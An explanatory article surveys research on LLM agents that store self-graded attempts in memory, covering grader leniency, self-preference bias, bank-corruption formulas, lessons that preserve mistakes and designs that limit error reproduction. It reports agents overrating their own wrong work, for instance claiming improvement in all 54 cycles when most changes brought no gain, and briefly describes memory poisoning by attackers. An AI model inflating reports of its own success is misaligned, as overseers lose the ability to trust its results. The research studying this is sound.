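# How LLM agents that grade their own work store and repeat their mistakes

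## How an agent learns from a memory it grades itself

A large language model (LLM) agent is a system in which a language model plans a task, calls tools such as a search engine or a database, reads the results, and continues until the task is done. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that govern its output, and those weights stay fixed in ordinary use. Without a separate memory, the agent therefore retains nothing from one task to the next.

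Many developers now give the agent a memory outside the model, so it can save what it did on one task and look it up on the next. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this external memory, such as text records and searchable indices, from internal memory, which is held in the weights and in the temporary state of a running model. An external record is easy to add, whereas retraining takes data and a lot of computing.

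An agent can learn from its old attempts only if something marks which of them worked. In a laboratory, an answer key can do that. Elsewhere, the agent usually has to grade itself, or a similar model grades it. When the grade is wrong, the agent saves a mistake as a success and may later copy it.

### The loop

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, built an agent of this kind for text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain-language question into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They ran it on the 1,534 development questions of BIRD, a public text-to-SQL benchmark over real databases. For each question the agent goes through five steps:

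1. It receives the question.
2. It retrieves the four past attempts whose questions most resemble the new one. A text encoder turns every question into a list of numbers, and the agent picks the stored lists that lie closest to the new list.
3. It answers. A planner reads the new question together with the four old attempts and drafts a plan, and an executor turns the plan into a single SQL query.
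4. It grades the query without seeing the correct one.
5. It writes the question, the query and the grade back into memory, where a later question can retrieve them.

One model serves as planner, executor and grader in three separate calls. The agent adds one attempt per question to its memory and never deletes any. BIRD supplies a reference query for each question, but the researchers ran these queries only to measure accuracy, and the agent had no access to them.

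One stored attempt is an *episode*. Asadolahi and colleagues write it as a triple,

$$m_i = (q_i, a_i, Q_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the task, $a_i$ the agent's answer (or, for longer tasks, its sequence of actions) and $Q_i$ the *stored score*, a number or label that says how useful or correct the episode is taken to be. The *memory bank* is the persistent collection from which the agent retrieves. In some designs it holds lessons drawn from past attempts instead of the attempts themselves.

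The text-to-SQL agent follows the design of Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, who give a formula that shows where the learning happens. The probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with memory bank $M$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c).$$

Here $c$ runs over the stored episodes, $\mu$ is the probability of retrieving a given episode, and $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is the probability that the model produces $a$ after reading it. Across tasks, $p_{\text{LLM}}$ stays fixed, and only the contents of the memory bank $M$ and, in some versions, the retrieval rule $\mu$ change. The agent therefore learns, for better or worse, only through changes in what the bank holds and how the agent retrieves from it.

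### One question, two runs

In an invented example, a shop keeps one table of customers and one of orders. Three customers in Austria placed orders in 2025: Anna three times, Ben once and Clara once. A manager asks how many customers in Austria placed an order in 2025, and the right answer is 3.

Suppose the agent writes this query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.id)
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
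WHERE c.country = 'Austria' AND o.year = 2025;
```

Joining the two tables produces five rows, one per order, and Anna appears in three of them. `DISTINCT` makes the database count each customer once, so the query returns 3. The grader passes the answer, and the agent stores the episode with a score of 1. Some weeks later, another manager asks how many Norwegian customers bought something in 2024. The agent retrieves the Austrian episode, changes the country and the year, and again gets the right answer.

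A second run of the Austrian question from the same starting point can produce a different query, because language models do not always generate the same text twice. In this run, the query begins `SELECT COUNT(c.id)`, without `DISTINCT`, so it returns 5, the number of orders, instead of the number of customers. Little about the query looks wrong, since it runs, joins the right tables, filters on the right country and year, and returns one believable number. The model wrote the query to count customers, and when it grades the query, it still treats the result as a count of customers and passes it. The agent also stores this episode with a score of 1.

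When the Norwegian question arrives, the planner receives the faulty query as an example of a past success. It copies the query's structure, so the new query also counts orders. The grader will probably pass the new query for the same reason it passed the old one. The bank will then hold two apparent successes with the same mistake, even though every step except the grading worked as intended.

### Measuring the gap between grade and truth

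*Ground truth* is whether the answer was in fact correct. Experimenters know it, and people running an agent in deployment usually do not. A *self-grade* is a score that the agent, or the same model in another role, gives its own answer without seeing the correct one. In the agent just described the stored score is the self-grade, until something corrects it. *Inflation* is the amount by which the stored score exceeds the episode's true value. With $r_i$ for the self-grade and $U_i$ for the true value,

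$$b_i = r_i - U_i.$$

If the self-grade and the true value can each be only 0 or 1, the query without `DISTINCT` has a self-grade of 1, a true value of 0 and an inflation of 1. A correct answer that the grader passes has an inflation of 0. If the grader rejects a correct answer, the inflation is −1, and the agent loses a good example but doesn't store a bad one.

A grader's *leniency* is the probability that it passes a wrong answer, and its *sensitivity* is the probability that it passes a right one. A grader that passes everything scores 1 on both, so its grades carry no information. Asadolahi and colleagues measured leniencies from 0.31 for one model on factual questions to 0.76 on SQL.

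A *trusted memory* is an episode whose stored score marks it as a success, and *bank corruption* is the share of trusted memories that are wrong. Corruption depends on the agent as much as on the grader. Suppose a grader has sensitivity 0.9 and leniency 0.5, and the agent answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly. The grader passes 63 of the right answers and 15 of the 30 wrong ones, so 15 of 78 trusted memories are wrong, or 19%. If the agent gets only 40 right, the same grader passes 36 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and corruption rises to 45%. Self-grading is therefore most dangerous on tasks the agent finds hard, which are also the tasks where we most want it to learn.

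The harm a corrupt memory bank does depends on *coupling*, which is how much the agent's error rate rises with the share of retrieved memories that are trusted but wrong. An agent that ignored its memory would have a coupling of zero, so the bank would neither harm nor help it. With a coupling of 0.4, the error rate rises by 20 percentage points when that share goes from zero to half.

### Why the stored score acts as a reward

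In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that measures how well a system did, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. The stored score has much the same effect without training. Some agents retrieve their highest-scoring episodes, so the score determines which old answers the model sees. The text-to-SQL agent retrieves episodes by similarity alone, but its planner sees each episode's score, which affects whether it treats an old query as a pattern to follow or a mistake to avoid. In both cases, the agent tends to reuse ways of answering that once received a high score.

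Asadolahi and colleagues treat the score as a proxy reward, a stand-in for real success, and the agent improves only as far as the score tracks that success. Raising a measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure is called *reward hacking*. Self-graded memory has a similar problem, but a lenient grader and an ordinary mistake are enough to cause it, even if nothing in the loop aims for a high grade.

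On a benchmark the proxy can be very good. A researcher can compare a factual answer with a key, run a program against a set of tests, or check that the agent's query returns the same results as a reference query. The manager who asks how many Austrians placed an order doesn't already know the number, so there is no key to check the answer against. Users sometimes report errors, but often only after the agent has written the episode to memory. A setting is *label-free* when no ground truth is available at the time of writing to memory, and in such a setting the agent usually relies on a model's opinion instead.

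Other evidence may still come from a *verifier*, which is any second source of judgement about an episode, such as another model, a search for supporting documents, or a program run. An *answer-free check* tests for likely error without using a reference answer, for instance by checking whether a query runs and returns any rows. The query without `DISTINCT` would pass that check because it runs without error and returns 5.

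### Where three designs get their success signal

*Reflexion* (2023) is an early and influential design for an agent that learns from stored text. The agent attempts a task, receives a pass/fail signal or a number from its environment, and turns that feedback into a short written summary, which it reads before its next attempt. The test tasks covered decision-making in a simulated environment, multi-step factual questions and Python programming. In the design as described, the agent writes the lesson itself, but the environment grades the attempt.

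The memory can be very small. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a reimplementation in which an evaluator scores the record after each action, and a score of zero triggers a written reflection. The memory holds at most three reflections and drops the oldest first. A bad lesson therefore disappears once three newer ones have arrived, whereas an append-only memory can keep it indefinitely.

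Memento keeps a bank of past episodes that grows across tasks. Zhou and colleagues store both successes and failures, but save only the final step of each attempt to keep the bank compact. The simpler version retrieves the episodes most similar to the current task. The other trains a small neural network, separate from the language model, to predict from past rewards whether an episode will be a good reference for that task. In this second version, the reward both labels the episodes that the planner reads and trains the retriever to select them, so a wrong reward would mislead the planner and the retriever.

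In Memento's mathematics, the environment returns a reward after an action, and in the research tasks that Zhou and colleagues study, that reward is 0 or 1. They do not specify what computes it when the agent saves an episode, though their test sets have reference answers. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require planning and tools, the agent built its memory bank over three rounds on the public validation questions, then used it on test questions with hidden answers. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it leaves open what should supply the reward in an office where nobody has the answers. Asadolahi and colleagues used a self-grade as the reward and kept Memento's loop and text encoder. Their findings therefore apply to Memento's architecture with a self-grade added, and do not show that the published system stored inflated scores.

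In *REASONINGBANK* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), agents browse websites or repair software with no ground truth available while they work. In the web version, a judge running on the same underlying model as the agent reads the user's request, the record of actions, the final state of the page and the agent's reply, then outputs success or failure. Under its instructions, if the user asked for a shop's most-searched items, for example, the judge should look for a step in which the agent sorted the items by number of searches.

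The verdict then determines what kind of lesson the agent keeps. If the attempt was judged a success, the model explains why it worked and extracts strategies from it, and if it was judged a failure, the model reflects on the causes and writes advice on how to avoid them. Each attempt yields at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The agent adds them to the bank without pruning. By default, it retrieves the lessons from the most similar past task when it starts a new one.

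When the judge passes a failed attempt, the model explains why the approach succeeded and stores the explanation as general advice, which may look sensible even on tasks quite unlike the original. A person could trace the advice back to its origin because the bank file keeps the full record of actions, but the agent's prompt contains only the title and content of each lesson. On the shopping tasks, the judge's verdicts matched the true labels only 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues still report better results with the memory than without it, so an imperfect grader does not by itself make a memory harmful.

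### How this differs from memory poisoning

Security researchers study a related problem called memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading information in an agent's memory. The agent later retrieves it and acts on it, much as the text-to-SQL agent acts on its faulty query. Asadolahi and colleagues distinguish this from self-graded memory, where the agent itself writes the false record in the normal course of its work.

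The right defence depends on where a bad record came from. A developer may be able to stop an intruder by restricting who can write to the memory bank, or by tracing each record to its source and discarding those from unknown users. These measures would not have prevented the Austrian episode, because an authorised user asked a genuine question, the agent answered it through its normal process, and the usual write step saved the result. To find the fault, a person or a program has to examine the query itself and notice that it counts orders.

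## Grading: why wrong answers receive high scores

When a model grades its own answer, it usually has no new information. It relies on the same assumptions that produced the answer, as with the query without `DISTINCT`.

Some mistakes are slips. A model may know that Anna appears three times in the joined table and still leave out the keyword, and a second reading has a fair chance of catching the error. A second reading helps much less when the model is wrong about the table itself, or about a date or a name, because it will probably be wrong in the same way when it grades. A self-grader therefore tends to catch slips and pass misconceptions. This is a problem for the agent's memory because a misconception is likely to affect the next similar task too.

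Asadolahi and colleagues use $Z$ to mean the model's internal computation on a task, including what it believes about the subject. Both the answer and the self-grade depend on $Z$, so one fault in $Z$ can produce both a wrong answer and a high score. Grading in a separate call does not fix this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a critique from another model call is still an inference from much the same record unless the critic has something new to observe.

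### Evidence from self-correction

In self-correction, a model reviews its answer and revises it if it finds a fault. A model that graded itself reliably could keep its right answers and revise only the wrong ones. Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues tested language models on reasoning problems in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). According to the summary in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, self-correction often failed and sometimes lowered performance, while reliable outside feedback improved it. *AhaPro* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, adds that models without such feedback may even change right answers.

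That experiment used models from 2023, so the effect may be larger or smaller today. Newer results are mixed. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small language models, including some trained to reason at length, beyond some point accuracy falls as self-correction gets longer. *AhaPro* cites two results that are more hopeful. Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that models correct their reasoning better when given the location of the error, and Kumar and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to correct itself over several turns.

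Tyen's result suggests that much of the difficulty in self-correction is finding the error, which a grader also has to do. Self-correction is only indirect evidence about grading, though, because a model can notice that an answer is wrong and still fail to produce a better one.

### Self-preference

Research on language models as judges has found that many show *self-preference*, meaning they rate their own output more highly than it deserves. This is hard to measure, since a strong model may rate its own answers higher simply because they are better.

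*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models answered medical questions and ranked the answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and every judge showed the bias, including those whose answers were among the weakest. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares each judge with human labels and six unrelated judges, and most of the judges it evaluates still favoured answers from their own model or model family.

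Some models do not favor their own answers. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three models rated chatbot replies for psychological safety. The Gemini judge gave its own replies 4.14 on average, while the other two judges gave them 3.16. GPT-5 and Claude were each about 0.12 points harsher on their own replies.

One proposed cause is familiarity. A model assigns high probability to text like its own, and Wataoka and colleagues (2024) argued that judges reward such text whoever wrote it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by comparing a judge's own outputs with others about equally familiar to it, using a ratio that stays above 1 if self-preference remains. Among the most familiar outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. On the coding tasks, it reached 1.88 for outputs the judge recognised as its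 own, so familiarity is probably not the whole explanation.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the answer fixed and changed only its place in the conversation. In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software repositories and rated them for correctness from 0 to 10. When a user presented the patches in a new conversation, the model rated a patch that passed the tests above one that failed in 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

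Most of the damage came from incorrect patches, whose ratings rose more than those of correct ones. Explicitly telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference, and letting it reason more did not consistently help.

The grader's scores therefore depend on where it sees the answer and what else it sees. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that models judging their own answers had about the same pass rates as when they acted as outside judges and could read the reasoning behind the answer. When the outside judges couldn't read the reasoning, the pass rates were quite different. A developer can act on both findings with little effort by starting a new conversation for the grader and leaving out the plan that led to the query.

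These precautions address presentation and cannot give the grader knowledge it lacks. The 99% figure shows that grading can work very well on some tasks. But the text-to-SQL agent already grades in a separate call, and its grader still passed about three quarters of the wrong queries.

### Leniency on factual questions

Self-preference studies mostly compare scores or ranks, but leniency is a more useful measure for a memory bank. To measure it, Asadolahi and colleagues had each model grade its own answers to factual questions, then determined which answers were right. They pooled three runs per model.

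| Model | Leniency | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.26–0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.54 | 0.49–0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.36–0.47 |

The researchers warn against reading this as a ranking, because they did not establish the correct answers in the same way for every model. The numbers do support the conclusion that models from two companies passed between 30% and 50% of their own wrong answers, and that a frontier model did too. These figures are averages, and the inflation varied by topic, so a grader with an overall leniency of 0.31 may pass far more of its errors on some subjects.

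The Haiku figure also conflicts with other numbers in the same paper. Asadolahi and colleagues describe a bank of 300 Haiku memories. Of these, 144 were trusted, but only 15 of the trusted memories were correct, so 129 wrong answers had passed. Even if all 156 untrusted memories were wrong too, the leniency would be 129 out of 285, or 0.45, which is well above the interval in the table. If some of them were right, it would be higher.

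The two figures probably come from different sets of answers. An interval as narrow as 0.26 to 0.35 requires roughly 330 or more wrong answers by the usual formula for a proportion, more than the bank of 300 could contain. The paper does not explain the difference, so it seems safer to treat 0.31 as the low end for this model than as a settled value.

### From leniency to bank corruption

The earlier example with 100 questions can be turned into a general formula for bank corruption. Let $e$ be the agent's error rate, $\ell$ the grader's leniency and $s$ its sensitivity. Out of all answers, a share $e\ell$ is wrong and passes, and a share $(1-e)s$ is right and passes, so the corruption is

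$$p_0 = \frac{e\ell}{e\ell + (1-e)s}.$$

Asadolahi and colleagues call this the one-shot corruption, because it leaves out any effect that stored mistakes have on later answers. With the leniency of 0.31 and an assumed sensitivity of 0.9, an agent that errs half the time gets

$$p_0 = \frac{0.5 \times 0.31}{0.5 \times 0.31 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.26.$$

If the agent is wrong 90% of the time, the same grader produces a bank in which 76% of the stored answers are wrong. The table below gives the corruption for other error rates and for the higher leniencies from the factual banks, again with a sensitivity of 0.9.

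| Leniency | 10% errors | 30% errors | 50% errors | 70% errors | 90% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 4% | 13% | 26% | 45% | 76% |
| 0.45 | 5% | 18% | 33% | 54% | 82% |
| 0.54 | 6% | 20% | 38% | 58% | 84% |

Differences between the columns are much larger than differences between the rows. The reason is easier to see if we write the formula in odds, the ratio of wrong answers to right ones:

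$$\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = \frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{\ell}{s}.$$

Grading multiplies the agent's odds of error by $\ell/s$, which is about a third when the leniency is 0.31. This reduces the share of wrong answers, and on easy tasks it leaves fairly few in the memory bank. But an agent that errs nine times in ten produces nine wrong answers for every right one, and about three wrong answers for every right one remain after grading. With this grader, most of the trusted memories are wrong when the agent's error rate exceeds 74%.

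In the bank of 300 Haiku memories, 129 of the 144 trusted memories (90%) were wrong. If the grader passed nine in ten right answers, only about 17 of the 300 answers were right. A leniency of 0.45 would do limited harm on questions that the agent mostly gets right, but when right answers are this rare, the wrong answers that pass far outnumber them.

The formula assumes that the grader is equally good on easy and hard tasks. If the grader is more lenient on harder tasks, the figures in the right-hand columns are too optimistic. Such leniency seems plausible when a task is hard because the model has the wrong beliefs about it.

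### When the outcome is outside the text

A better-informed model might know the answer to a factual question, but the success of many other tasks depends on events that no grader can work out from the text it is given. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, built a small experiment on such a task. An agent edited the sign-up pages of a web app to increase sign-ups. A simulator, which the agent could not access, computed the number of sign-ups from four properties of the pages: whether they had a clear call to action, how large they were, how many steps they required and how long the text was.

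The agent had no memory bank of the kind described so far, but accepting a change had a similar effect to storing it as a success, since every later change built on it. Park and Choi ran the agent with three different graders, three times each, for six cycles per run:

- The self-report grader accepted any change that the agent made and gave reasons for.
- The judge was a stronger model that read the full files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions were to reject a change unless there was evidence for it.
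- The simulator grader accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups went up.

The agent claimed in all 54 cycles that its change was an improvement, but the simulator measured no gain in 56% of them. The self-report grader accepted every change, so its verdicts could not be used to tell which changes had produced a gain.

The judge did better, but not by enough. Of the 9 changes it accepted, 4 (0.44) had lowered sign-ups. This share is the counterpart of bank corruption and is easy to mistake for leniency, which is the share of changes without gain that the judge accepted (4 of 10, or 0.40). The judge also rejected 3 of the 8 real improvements, so its sensitivity was only 0.63.

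The judge's reasons were often sensible. It accepted a new header section with a list of benefits because the change looked clean, but sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected the removal of a verification step because this would only add unverified sign-ups, but the simulator counted 7 more sign-ups. A real business might well agree with the judge's second decision, so the simulator is also an imperfect measure of success.

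Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task whose outcome was visible in the text. The pages had to meet five stated requirements, such as exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of copy. The share of the judge's accepted changes that were unproductive fell from 0.44 to 0.00. The self-report grader still accepted every change, and half of them brought no gain.

The errors also made the final pages worse. In the self-report runs, sign-ups rose from an average of 33 to a peak of 95, then fell to 77 because the agent kept adding harmful changes. With the judge, sign-ups peaked at 100 and ended at 87. With the simulator, they ended at 113, or at 110 when the agent learned only whether a change had passed.

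The evidence is thin, because the paper is a preliminary draft by two independent researchers, who describe the experiment as a pilot with one agent model and one judge model. They wrote down their hypotheses beforehand but did not complete the procedure for freezing them, and they changed the definition of their main measure. It originally counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and by that definition all three graders score 0.00 on the sign-up task. The researchers also chose the simulator's weights, so the 0.44 could be quite different in another simulated world. The two tasks are not fully comparable either, since the unproductive changes in the visible task were harmless extras, while those that the judge accepted in the hidden task did damage. The direction of the result is still plausible, because a judge cannot tell from the page how users will respond to it.

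### Agents that run their own checks

Many agents can test their work as well as read it. An agent with a command line can run its program, write tests and inspect the files it has produced. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined how well these checks work for ten agents on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, with three runs per task.

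For each run, the researchers found the first complete solution, rebuilt it in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official test on it. Three language models read the record of the run and labelled what the agent's own checks had shown. The researchers could then compare those checks with the official result.

The agents checked their work after 99.5% of complete solutions, although their basic instructions didn't tell them to. The checks found no error in about 90% of the correct solutions, but they found an error in only 61% of the wrong ones. Since 68% of the first solutions were wrong, only 52% of those that passed the checks were correct. A memory bank that stored the first solutions that passed would therefore be almost half wrong.

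Two of the ten agents show how much depends on the error rate:

| | Average of ten agents | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solutions that were right | 32% | 12% | 49% |
| Wrong solutions whose error the checks exposed | 61% | 70% | 50% |
| Passed solutions that were right | 52% | 30% | 64% |
| Exposed errors that the agent repaired | 49% | 24% | 75% |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, exposed a larger share of its errors than GPT-5.5, yet a pass from its checks was less than half as reliable. It had many more wrong solutions, as in the right-hand columns of the corruption table. GPT-5.5 may have exposed a smaller share of its errors because stronger models make fewer obvious ones, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

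Nearly all the errors that agents missed when checking a running program were ones that their checks had not exposed. The annotators counted an error as exposed whenever the output contradicted the task, even if the agent didn't notice at first. The agent chooses what to check, and its beliefs about the task guide that choice too. To find the double counting in the Austrian query, for example, an agent would have to suspect the join before it thought to list the customers by name.

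Even when their checks correctly exposed an error, the agents fixed it only 49% of the time. Average accuracy still rose from 32% for the first solution to 57% by the end of the run, so an agent that saves its final solution will usually store a better one than an agent that saves its first. The study does not report how reliable a passing check is after a repair.

The labels contain some errors. On 20 runs that people had checked by hand, the three annotating models got between 77% and 87% of the labels right, and the researchers used a majority vote to reduce the mistakes. All ten agents ran in the same software framework, and they might check less often or differently in another one.

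When an agent's check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. The agents were far less reliable when they judged a solution correct, so an episode that such an agent marks as a failure is much more likely to be labeled correctly than one it marks as a success.

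## Storing: what to keep and who decides

Once an attempt has a grade, the agent must decide whether to store it in memory and in what form. It can store every attempt, only those that passed, or only those that pass a further test. It can save the raw record (the task, the actions and the outcome) or a lesson that a model draws from that record. The text-to-SQL agent takes the simplest option in both cases and saves every query with its grade.

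An agent that saves only successes never copies a query it knew to be wrong. But it also discards its failures, and Luo and colleagues found that failure labels are usually more reliable than success labels. Failures can be worth keeping. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent completed 86.8% of new tasks with lessons from good decisions only, 83.8% with corrections of bad decisions only, and 96.3% with both.

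An agent learns less from its failures when it has no success to compare them with. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drew lessons from eight attempts at the same task on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. The lessons raised success on later tasks by 23 percentage points when most attempts had succeeded, 13 points when most had failed, and 3.3 points when all had failed.

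A raw record preserves what happened, so a developer can rerun the Austrian query and find the double counting. But it is long, and the agent has to work out which parts matter each time it reads it. A lesson is shorter and can apply to tasks that look quite different. In one case from Song and colleagues, the agent had to create a project on GitLab, a site for sharing code, and add two members. It succeeded once in eight attempts. A link labelled as an invitation to team members led to a help page, and Hippo stored a lesson that explained this and described the right steps. On four similar tasks, the agent went from succeeding in none of eight attempts to succeeding in all eight. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, but it shows why developers want lessons.

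The risk, as with ReasoningBank, is that a lesson leaves out the example it came from. From the faulty Austrian query, a model might conclude that "to count customers who ordered, join them to their orders and count the IDs". This advice omits the five rows that would reveal the mistake.

### Lessons that preserve the mistake

A lesson can be wrong even when the grade is right. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a task whose rules prohibit paying for reservation changes with travel certificates. An agent tries to pay with one anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and retry with the same prohibited payment method.

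Zhu and colleagues call this the *Self-Confirmation Trap*, in which an agent makes an error during the task and then endorses or excuses it in the lesson it stores. Here the agent knew that it had failed but was wrong about why, so a reliable success signal would not have kept the bad advice out of memory. An accurate note that the system had rejected the certificate doesn't count as a trap. Neither does an error that first appears while the model is writing the lesson, so the trap rate covers only some of the bad lessons.

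To measure how many stored lessons were traps, three people compared the lessons with the attempts behind them, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. The lessons came from retail customer-service tasks on which at least one attempt had failed. When an agent simply reflected on its own attempt, 22% of its lessons were traps. The rate was 16% for ReasoningBank and 11% for a ReasoningBank variant that compares four attempts by the same model. The paper doesn't give the number of lessons, so it is hard to say how precise these rates are.

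The researchers also selected new tasks for which the agent retrieved a known trap and ran them with the lesson intact, removed or corrected, 60 times each.

| Lesson in memory | Runs that repeated the error | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The agent still made the error in 30% of runs without the lesson, perhaps because the misconception behind it was still in the model. That would also explain why correcting the lesson worked better than deleting it. These are selected cases, so they show the harm a trap can do once the agent retrieves it, not the average harm across all tasks.

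### Review by several models

Execute–Distill–Verify, the remedy Zhu and colleagues propose, divides the work between three models. Two models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work. The third compares the four attempts, using the task's rules and tool feedback, and proposes one to three lessons. The first two models then review each lesson separately, with instructions to reject it by default. A lesson enters the memory bank only if both approve it. None of the models sees a reference answer.

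In one test, human labelers marked 20% of a pool of proposed lessons as wrong. One reviewer model passed 40% of these wrong lessons and the other passed 32%, but only 12% got past both. If their mistakes had been unrelated, about 13% would have got past both (0.40 × 0.32). The two models therefore seem to have shared few blind spots on this pool, although its size is again unknown.

In the corruption formula, the pair had a leniency of 0.12 and a sensitivity of 0.82. It reduced the share of wrong lessons from 20% to 3.5%, but it also discarded 18% of the correct lessons. If 70% of the proposed lessons were wrong, the same rates would give a corruption of about 25%.

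A weakness of the main tests was that they used the same tasks from which the agent had built its memory. For τ²-bench, which tests customer service under written rules, Zhu and colleagues also built the memory on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. The table shows success rates averaged over airline, retail and telecom tasks.

| Method | Same tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 76.4% | 76.4% |
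| Reflection on one's own attempt | 77.7% | 76.5% |
| ReasoningBank | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| ReasoningBank with four attempts | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Execute–Distill–Verify | 86.6% | 85.1% |

Execute–Distill–Verify kept most of its gain on new tasks, where simple reflection gave almost no benefit. It also came first on two other benchmarks, though only on repeated tasks. On Mind2Web, which tests web navigation, its step completion rate was 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points higher than that of ReasoningBank with four attempts. On MMTB, a test of tool use, it scored 58.1 against 55.7.

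Building the memory took 1.85 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as simple reflection, and ReasoningBank with four attempts took 1.63 times as many. Later savings offset some of the extra tokens, because the agent used 21% fewer on the retail tasks with the memory than without it.

Unanimous review accounts for only part of the improvement. Most of it seems to come from comparing several attempts and letting a different model write the lessons. On the retail tasks, the success rate was 82.9% with simple reflection, 87.1% with Execute–Distill–Verify without the review, and 88.6% with the full method. Adding a similar review to ReasoningBank with four attempts raised the success rate by only 0.4 points. The paper gives no error margins for these differences.

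The reviewers read the old attempts but do not try out the lesson. They may also share the misconception, since they are the same models that attempted the task. The review prompt also puts the task's rules and the lessons from memory in the same field, a weakness Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Reviewers could then mistake a faulty old lesson for a rule and approve a new faulty lesson because of it.

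### Errors that return after deletion

An old lesson can also affect new ones through the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent has stored the advice to count IDs after joining customers to orders. It follows this advice on the Norwegian question and saves the query. A developer then deletes the bad advice, but when the agent later looks through its old queries for useful patterns, it finds the Norwegian one and draws the same advice from it.

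Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. Deleting a lesson doesn't change the records that the agent produced under its influence, or remove other lessons already drawn from them. The same limit applies when an agent prunes lessons by their past usefulness, unless it also removes their descendants. Wang and colleagues break the process into three probabilities:

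$$\Pr(\text{a faulty lesson with a faulty ancestor enters memory}) = q\,\alpha\,\eta.$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the model draws its new lesson from records made with a faulty lesson in context, $\alpha$ is the probability that the new lesson is then faulty too, and $\eta$ is the probability that the agent stores such a lesson. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, their product is 0.1, so one in ten new lessons would be drawn from such records, faulty and stored. The formula doesn't establish that errors multiply over time, or even that the old lesson caused the new one, since a model that often writes bad lessons would have a high $\alpha$ whatever it had read before.

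The paper's own design, Anti-Persistence, sets $\eta$ to zero. The agent keeps records of its attempts and their outcomes but never stores a lesson. For each new task, it either reads similar records directly or asks a model to turn them into patterns to imitate, a plan, or warnings about past failures. It usually chooses the option that worked best on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call and a bonus for options it has rarely tried. It discards the guidance after the task. Bad guidance can still influence the record of that one task, so the design limits error reproduction but doesn't eliminate it.

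The researchers tested three open-weight models (Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it) on three benchmarks: ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (elementary science tasks in a text environment). In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory, then attempted a separate set of test tasks with the memory frozen. After the last round, the average success rate across the nine pairs of model and benchmark was 59.9% with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% with raw records alone, 49.0% with lessons alone and 49.3% with both records and lessons. It was about 41% without memory.

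Stored lessons helped on average, but raw records helped more, and adding lessons to the records made the results worse. Anti-Persistence was the best method in seven of the nine combinations. It also used the fewest model calls of the four memory designs, though only slightly fewer than raw records (about 9.3 per task, compared with 9.5).

In a more direct comparison, the agent wrote the same kinds of guidance but either discarded it or stored it for later. Discarding was better in all four settings tested. The difference was largest for Llama on ALFWorld (54.7% with discarding, 26.7% with storing) and smallest for Qwen on the same benchmark (96.0% and 92.7%). Another experiment on WebShop added a fixed set of stored lessons to Anti-Persistence, and success fell from 56% to 44%, even though a strong model had screened the lessons.

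These results support discarding lessons, but they don't show that error reproduction is the reason it helps. Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They traced each new lesson to its ancestors, the stored lessons the agent had in view when it produced the records behind the new one. They flagged a lesson as harmful if success was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where the agent retrieved it than on those where it didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 points.

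This is only an association. Some lessons may look harmful because the agent retrieves them mostly on hard tasks, and their descendants may come up on the same tasks. The paper gives no group sizes, and the researchers did not recheck the totals against the logs for the current version.

In all these experiments, the environment reported whether an attempt had succeeded. A text-to-SQL agent that used Anti-Persistence but graded its own work would still save the faulty Austrian query as a success, and could build guidance from it every time the query came up.

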